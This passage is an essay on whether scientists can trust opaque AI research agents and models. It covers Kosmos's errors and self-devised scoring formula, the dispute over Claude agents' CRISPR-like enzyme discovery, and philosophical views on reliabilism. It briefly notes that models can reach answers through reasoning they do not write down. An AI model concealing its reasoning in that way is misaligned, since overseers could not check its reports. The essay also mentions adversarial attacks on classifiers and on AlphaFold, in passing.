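The specialist might notice an error message in r12, but she would need a colleague who knew the statistics and could read the code to judge whether the replacement method was sound. This failure was visible because the merged columns had different lengths and the test could not run properly. If the lengths had matched, the program could have produced an ordinary-looking number from the wrong rows.

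Kosmos also proposed a mechanism, with a link to notebook r41. It suggested that a variant in the SOD2 gene disrupts a site where miR-222, a small RNA molecule, attaches and affects how much of the protein the cell makes. A specialist can check this claim against current databases of predicted attachment sites, which list none for miR-222 at that position. Published research shows that miR-222 attaches to this region of SOD2's messenger RNA and regulates the protein, but it doesn't identify the exact site. A reader who checked only that this research existed and was relevant would have accepted the claim.

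### A formula that scores its own evidence

In a project on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos invented a score for ranking variants that might protect against the disease, without anyone asking it to:

score = *P* × (1 + *C* + *E*)

*P* is the probability that this variant, rather than one of its neighbours, is responsible for the effect. *C* is the number of data types, out of three, that point in the expected direction. *E* adds one point if the variant is predicted to disrupt the attachment of a protein that controls genes, and another if there is supporting evidence from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that shows where proteins attach to DNA. The top variant scored 6, the maximum.

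A biologist can read this formula as easily as a term in the pneumonia model. She might object that a computer prediction and a laboratory result each earn one point. She might also doubt the evidence that the score works, which is that variants in the top fifth had ChIP-seq support 3.3 times as often as those in the bottom fifth. ChIP-seq support itself earns a point, so some difference would appear even if the score were useless, unless the test left that point out. She can spot this possible problem from the formula, but someone has to open the notebook to find out whether the test excluded the point.

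Knowledge of the subject also helps experts spot impossible results. When Kosmos analysed the wiring of animal brains, a standard software package gave it some curves whose centres lay far below any value in the data. The researchers who checked its work recognised these as nonsense and ignored them.

### How much there is to check

Mitchener and colleagues estimate how long a person would need to do what Kosmos does in one run. At 15 minutes a paper and two hours a notebook, the average run comes to

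1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours = 707 hours

or about four months of full-time work. Research groups that had used Kosmos put it higher, at about six months.

These figures are for doing the work, and checking it should be quicker. But even at half an hour each, the notebooks alone would take a skilled programmer 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Few laboratories would put that much time into every report. The links are useful because the biologist can choose the conclusion she would act on, find the three or four notebooks that support it, and ask a colleague to read only those.

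This approach can miss a mistake made at the start, when an agent collects the data. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several research agents, including one from Edison, to fetch viral sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, so every later step could run correctly on the wrong sequences. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a tool called gget virus, which retrieves the sequences in a fixed way. Such a tool also makes checking easier, because a biologist can compare one search request with what she wanted instead of reading a new program each time.

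Some products now put the evidence next to the result. Anthropic's Claude Science shows a figure in the same window as the code that drew it, and the user can edit the code (Buntz, 2026). This is convenient for a biologist who programs, but one who doesn't would gain more from a plain list of the choices behind the figure, such as which samples the agent left out and why.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* that journals may require a full record of an agent's work, including its code, tool use and written reasoning. The code and the record of tool use show what the agent did, but the written reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can reach an answer through computations it never writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

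### The search that found a CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, a record of this kind became part of a dispute over who made a discovery. Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents for 21 hours, had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria.

The agents were looking for unusual *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected about 200,000, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes how one agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats while looking at the raw DNA beside an odd enzyme. The agent compared the repeats with known families, counted the units, searched the literature and submitted the system for human review.

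The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a long series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, has a similar layout. Short sequences between its repeats guide an enzyme to its target.

Human scientists then tested ART in the laboratory. When a virus carrying it infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats produced distinct short RNA molecules. This shows that the repeats are active, but nobody knows what the RNAs do, what the partner gene is for, or whether the system can edit anything. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further study.

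### Who guided the search?

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "autonomously", with people supplying only the first prompt and the later laboratory work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. He had studied the system for four years and suspected that the discovery had drawn on his work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. He had used Claude extensively and kept unpublished drafts and analyses in a private account.

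Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. Recul reports that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his research and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on a good deal of earlier knowledge and human direction. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

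If Mestre's drafts describe the same repeats, the pattern is more likely to be real, and Claude is less likely to have been the first to notice it. Dated copies of the drafts could show who was first, but not whether one finding had influenced the other.

Anthropic has published some evidence about how the search went. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. The researchers also identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that an agent spotted the pattern in the data during the search, rather than just repeating what a person had told it to find.

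The transcripts are weaker evidence about earlier guidance. People chose to search for reverse transcriptases, and biologists already knew that the genes for these enzymes often sit beside a partner gene and stretches of DNA that produce RNA. Anthropic says the same team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. A model could learn in training which oddities would interest a specialist, and no session transcript would record that. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems do well at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

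The Kosmos team faced a similar doubt. Kosmos had reproduced the main results of a paper on brain wiring that was already online, so its models might have been trained on it. The team confirmed that Kosmos had not opened the paper during the run, then repeated the run with models whose training data ended before the paper appeared, and got the same main results. Anthropic could try this with a model trained before Mestre first gave Claude his analyses, if an old enough model is capable of the search. Success would largely rule out his drafts as the source, but failure would be harder to interpret because the older model might just be less capable.

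The answer also affects what other biologists can expect from such agents. If 950 agents found ART after a single general prompt, a laboratory with no specialist in these enzymes might reasonably try its own search. But if the search succeeded because experts shaped it at every stage, the laboratory would need such experts too.

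## The argument over trusting what nobody can follow

A laboratory with no specialist in a subject can check little of what a research agent reports about it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone in that position can be justified in believing the result. The most detailed argument that they can is *computational reliabilism*, the view of the philosopher Juan Durán and several colleagues. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, worked it out for computer simulations, and Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to machine learning. In outline:

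1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can establish that a program is reliable without following its steps.
3. They can therefore be justified in believing its results without transparency.

The idea that reliable processes justify beliefs comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there even if she knows nothing about the retina, because eyesight is usually accurate about such things. Durán counts a program as reliable if it *would* usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases. A program that got ten diagnoses right by luck would still be unreliable, because reliability depends on the program's tendency to give correct results, not just its record.

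Durán and Formanek argue that to follow a program's steps, a person would need access to all of them and enough time to check them, which nobody has. They compare this with the position of mathematicians, who cannot inspect every whole number but can prove claims about all of them by methods such as induction. The comparison overstates the case a little, because testing a program does not give the certainty that induction does.

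Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that explanations do not solve the problem either. A doctor may receive a heatmap meant to show how a network reached its diagnosis. But another program made the heatmap, and she has no more insight into that program than into the network. This is a good objection to after-the-fact explanations that nobody has tested. It is much weaker against a readable model, such as the pneumonia curves, because the doctor reads the model itself.

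Durán's definition has the odd consequence that two biologists who use the same reliable program are both justified in believing its output, even if one studied its test results and the other chose it because she liked its website. This is little help to someone deciding whether to spend a year on a prediction, who needs to know whether the program is reliable. Most of the dispute is therefore about what evidence could show this.

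### The evidence Durán accepts

The 2018 version of the view listed four sources of evidence: checks that the program works as intended and matches observations, agreement between different models, a history of success or failure, and expert knowledge. Durán now sorts the evidence, which he calls *reliability indicators*, into three types.

*Technical performance* includes how the developers collected their data, tested the program and handled errors. If a program predicts the course of a disease, its developers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Technical performance also includes failures, such as the software faults in Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, that gave patients overdoses. The developers had tested the machine too little, the operators could not understand its error messages, and it had no backup safety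 mechanism. An inspector could have noticed all three problems without tracing the software's computations.

*Computer-based scientific practice* is about whether a program builds on what scientists already know. In 2020 researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on published papers and a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The people who build such a system also need expertise, for example to decide what "healthy" should mean in it.

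In the *social construction of reliability*, other scientists debate a result, try to reproduce it and compare it with what they already know. Critics of the baricitinib proposal warned that the drug also weakens the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. This could endanger patients with weak immune systems. The researchers who proposed the drug largely agreed, and further laboratory tests supported its use for other patients.

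Durán uses a 2016 study to show why technical performance is not enough to justify trusting a tool. The computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. They announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to research on either. Durán concludes that its outputs did not justify believing that anyone was a criminal.

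Durán describes all three types of evidence as external to the algorithm. That is true of tests and debates, but whether developers built accepted biology into a program is partly a fact about how the program works. So people can judge a program reliable without following every step, but they often need to know something about its design. Durán also admits that he has no general rule for weighing the types of evidence when they conflict, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

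### When a good record runs out

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recounts that the rocket's engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had always worked on that rocket, but Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store.

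Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone can never justify relying on a neural network. Developers can often train many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. Rare cases are another problem, because together they can be common. Suppose there are 500 kinds of unusual case, each making up one case in 10,000. Together they account for 5% of all cases. A random test of 10,000 cases has about a 37% chance of missing any given kind, so it would miss about 184 of the 500.

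Even AlphaFold has limits. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predicted structures can stay the same after sequence changes that should have altered them, and that the confidence scores can fail to flag the error.

Durán replies that a tool can be reliable under some conditions and not others. A face-recognition program may work well until people start wearing surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program, but they need not conclude that it was never reliable. Similarly, IBM's cancer program Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, though reporters found that the company had exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

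This limit on the claim is sensible, but it helps only users who can tell that the conditions have changed. Although anyone can see a mask, the biologist cannot tell whether her fungus differs from those in the training data in a way that affects the program's results.

She also has to decide which cases to judge it by. Imagine that its developers tested it on 1,000 genes:

| Cases used to measure reliability | Number of genes | Correct |
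|---|---|---|
| All fungi | 1,000 | 93.3% |
| Yeasts | 900 | 97% |
| Fungi that infect plants | 100 | 60% |
| Close relatives of her fungus | 5 | 40% |

The last row is the most relevant to her, but it has only five answers, two of them correct, which is too few for her to learn much from. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a method for choosing this range. Durán leaves the choice largely to the scientists concerned. They can at least choose the range before they see the results. The OECD's principles for toxicity models encourage this by asking for a defined range of chemicals. But to choose well, the scientists have to know which differences between fungi matter, and they may not know this when the subject is new.

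Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, objected that a tool can be accurate on average and still make a disastrous error. A program that identifies suspects might be right nearly every time but once place an innocent person at the scene of a murder. He thought one such error could be enough to stop calling the program reliable.

Durán's answer depends on the cause of the error. A random fault should disappear when someone reruns the program under the same conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic, and the evidence for the program's reliability was wrong or incomplete. NarxCare, which gives doctors a score for a patient's risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, a possibility nobody had checked for. Durán recommends that doctors question such results and compare them with the patient's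 history. This is good advice, but it relies on people to catch the serious errors that the earlier evidence of reliability missed.

### Results with no answer to compare

When a program discovers something new, nobody has the right answer yet to check it against. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, a Crooked Timber blog post on remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao, argues that answers to some problems are fragile if nobody can inspect the steps behind them. At the frontier of research, somebody very skilled has to check the answers.

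One solution is to test a program on known answers that are kept hidden, as CASP has done for protein structures since 1994, according to *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023). This gives strong evidence of how well the program works on similar proteins, but a biologist who uses it on an unfamiliar protein is again relying on its record.

Durán's other solution is to test the result itself. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that only looks for patterns in data and proposes the same drug. He says researchers should believe the result only after they have related it to what they know about COVID-19 and clinical trials have shown that the drug works. He grants that this shifts the reliability from the program to the people who interpret its output. This is a large concession, because the justification then comes from the trials, and the program only suggests a drug to test.

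AlphaFold is harder to classify, since biologists use many of its predictions without testing each one. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions are scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

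The paper rejects the last claim, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge need not belong to individuals. A reliabilist could instead drop the demand for a derivation. Song (2026) argues that AlphaFold's reliability comes both from matching the world and from how scientists connect the model and its predictions with their other work. This is close to Durán's view of social scrutiny.

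### Whether someone has to understand the program

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects to reliabilism for a different reason. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check. For example, a biologist who writes a paper with a statistician may be unable to judge the statistics. Many philosophers think this is acceptable only because she can *trust* the statistician, which is more than relying on him. If he makes up numbers, he has betrayed her and their colleagues can hold him responsible, whereas she has no one to blame if her thermometer breaks.

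On this view, relying on an instrument means trusting people. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but someone else does and can take responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that this fails for neural networks, because if nobody can know everything relevant about how a network reaches its results, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.

This affects value judgements as well as errors. A scientist who sets the threshold for a test decides how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real cases, and colleagues have to trust that the choice was reasonable. When such a trade-off emerges from training, perhaps nobody chose it. What a network responds to can also surprise its developers. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster, and Koskinen notes that it is not entirely clear why the patch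 works.

Koskinen argues that scientists can assess a colleague's claim even if human minds, like some programs, are opaque, because the colleague has to give a public justification that others can examine. They judge the claim by that justification, which need not resemble the thinking that led to it. A claim from an opaque program may have no separate justification. She agrees that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use these programs, but thinks they overlook the difference between trust and reliance.

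Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold as a counterexample. Nobody understands everything the network learned in training, but Ortmann argues that biologists need only have good empirical evidence that it is reliable for their purpose and be able to trust the researchers who tested it. The organisers of CASP, for instance, can answer for how they ran the test even though they cannot explain the network.

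A convincing reply to the claim that someone must understand the whole program is that people can be responsible for things they don't fully understand. A drug company has to answer for the safety of its products even if nobody knows how they work. If people could be responsible only for what they fully understood, developers could escape responsibility by building something incomprehensible. Testers can also measure a program's false alarms and missed cases, so a person can decide whether the trade-off between them is acceptable.

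But AlphaFold is an unusually favourable example, because it has had blind tests and experimenters have worked out many protein structures to compare it with. Koskinen's objection is much stronger for a research agent's interpretation of a new dataset, where there may be no comparable test and so no tester to trust.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but not for the reasons that justify relying on an instrument or an expert. He argues that there are two kinds of instruments.

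Some scientific instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas, and these release more electrons, producing a measurable electric charge. People can rely on such a device before they understand it. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of optics, and alchemists used litmus to detect acids long before chemists had the concept of pH. They had reason to think that a stable physical process connected the instrument to what they were observing. A neural network's output, by contrast, comes from a learned mathematical function, and no law of nature guarantees that the function will keep giving correct answers.

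Other instruments depend on theory. A simulation of a double pendulum uses known methods to solve known equations. It may run too fast for anyone to follow, but people can justify the equations and the methods and know when each applies. With a neural network, people know the arithmetic but not what principles, if any, the trained weights express.

Trust in an expert depends on her reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it, but this is sound only if someone in the chain of trust has examined the proof. If a network has reasons at all, nobody can examine them. Duede adds that using a heatmap is more like guessing an expert's reasons from how she would have answered slightly different questions than like hearing her state them.

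Neural networks differ less from physical instruments than Duede suggests. A network that reads X-rays receives its input from a physical process, and its developers trained it on earlier X-rays. But this connection does not ensure that the network relies on signs of disease rather than the letters at the edge of the image, so his main point still holds.

He concludes that relying on AI needs a new kind of justification, in which scientists study the model by observation and experiment, as they study nature. He considers the existing techniques promising but not yet robust. DeGrave and Janizek's experiments with the side markers on X-rays are a good example of this approach.

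### Black holes, where nobody can go and look

The Event Horizon Telescope is a hard test for all these views, because astronomers cannot visit a black hole to check a picture of it. The telescope combines radio dishes around the world into an array with roughly the resolution of a single dish the size of the Earth. Each pair of dishes supplies a small part of the information needed for an image, and all the pairs together leave so much missing that many very different images fit the data. An imaging program therefore has to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be.

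Doboszewski and Elder describe how the collaboration checked that these assumptions had not created the result. The collaboration used four imaging programs, each with many settings, to make images of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. It sorted the images into four groups by appearance. Three groups showed a ring and one did not, and overall the results strongly favoured a ring. The bright spots on the ring moved when the method or settings changed, so the astronomers did not treat them as real.

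If several methods make different assumptions and still produce the same feature, the feature probably does not come from any one of those assumptions. This argument is stronger the more the methods differ. Two of the four programs belong to the same family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated programs.

Doboszewski and Elder identify the simulations of hot gas around Sagittarius A\* as the opaque part of the project, rather than any of these imaging programs. None of the simulations matches all the observations, though two of the standard ones fail only on how the source varies over time. Even the experts cannot say with confidence which features of a simulation explain its successes and failures. They also have to test the simulations against properties of the black hole that they infer partly using simulations.

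The ring does not depend on the simulations, because the imaging programs do not use them. Estimates of the black hole's mass do rely on the simulations, so their opacity limits what astronomers can conclude from the picture but does not affect whether they should believe it.

Astronomers are now considering neural networks for imaging because they cannot keep up with the data. The collaboration published an image in 2024 from observations in 2018, and one in 2025 from observations in 2021. The array observes for about a week a year, and a planned successor would eventually observe year-round. A neural network could work much faster, but it would be too complex for anyone to follow.

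The independent checks that Doboszewski and Elder require would reduce the gain in speed if astronomers had to run the slower methods on everything, though they could perhaps check only a sample. Developers may also train the networks on the simulations of hot gas, in which case two networks could agree because they had learned the same mistake. Much as Sullivan argues for models in general, trust should depend on the evidence connecting each method to the black hole, and a second network trained on the same data adds little to that evidence.

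### What would count as enough

| Position | Enough evidence to believe an opaque program's result |
|---|---|
| Durán | Good technical performance, a sound connection to existing science, and scrutiny by other researchers, all for the kind of case in question |
| Koskinen | Someone who understands the program and can answer for it, or a public justification that does not depend on the program |
| Ortmann | Convincing tests of reliability in the relevant context, by researchers whom others can trust |
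| Duede | Studies of the model that show where it works and where it fails, since accuracy on test data is not enough |
| Doboszewski and Elder | A setting in which other methods check the result independently |

Evidence that justifies believing a result may not be enough to justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma point out that a doctor can be justified in believing a program's diagnosis and still have to work out what is best for the patient, who may not want the usual treatment.

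In other cases less evidence is enough, because people can act on a result without believing it. The biologist only wants help choosing an experiment. If the program is right about one gene in three and her own best guess would be right one time in twenty, she has good reason to follow it. Koskinen accepts the use of opaque programs to suggest hypotheses that scientists then test by other means.

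A reliabilist and Koskinen would disagree if the biologist wanted to skip the experiment and publish the gene's role in infection as a finding. The reliabilist could accept this in principle, given strong enough evidence from similar fungi, but Koskinen could not, because the biologist would be asking her colleagues to believe a claim that nobody could justify without the program.
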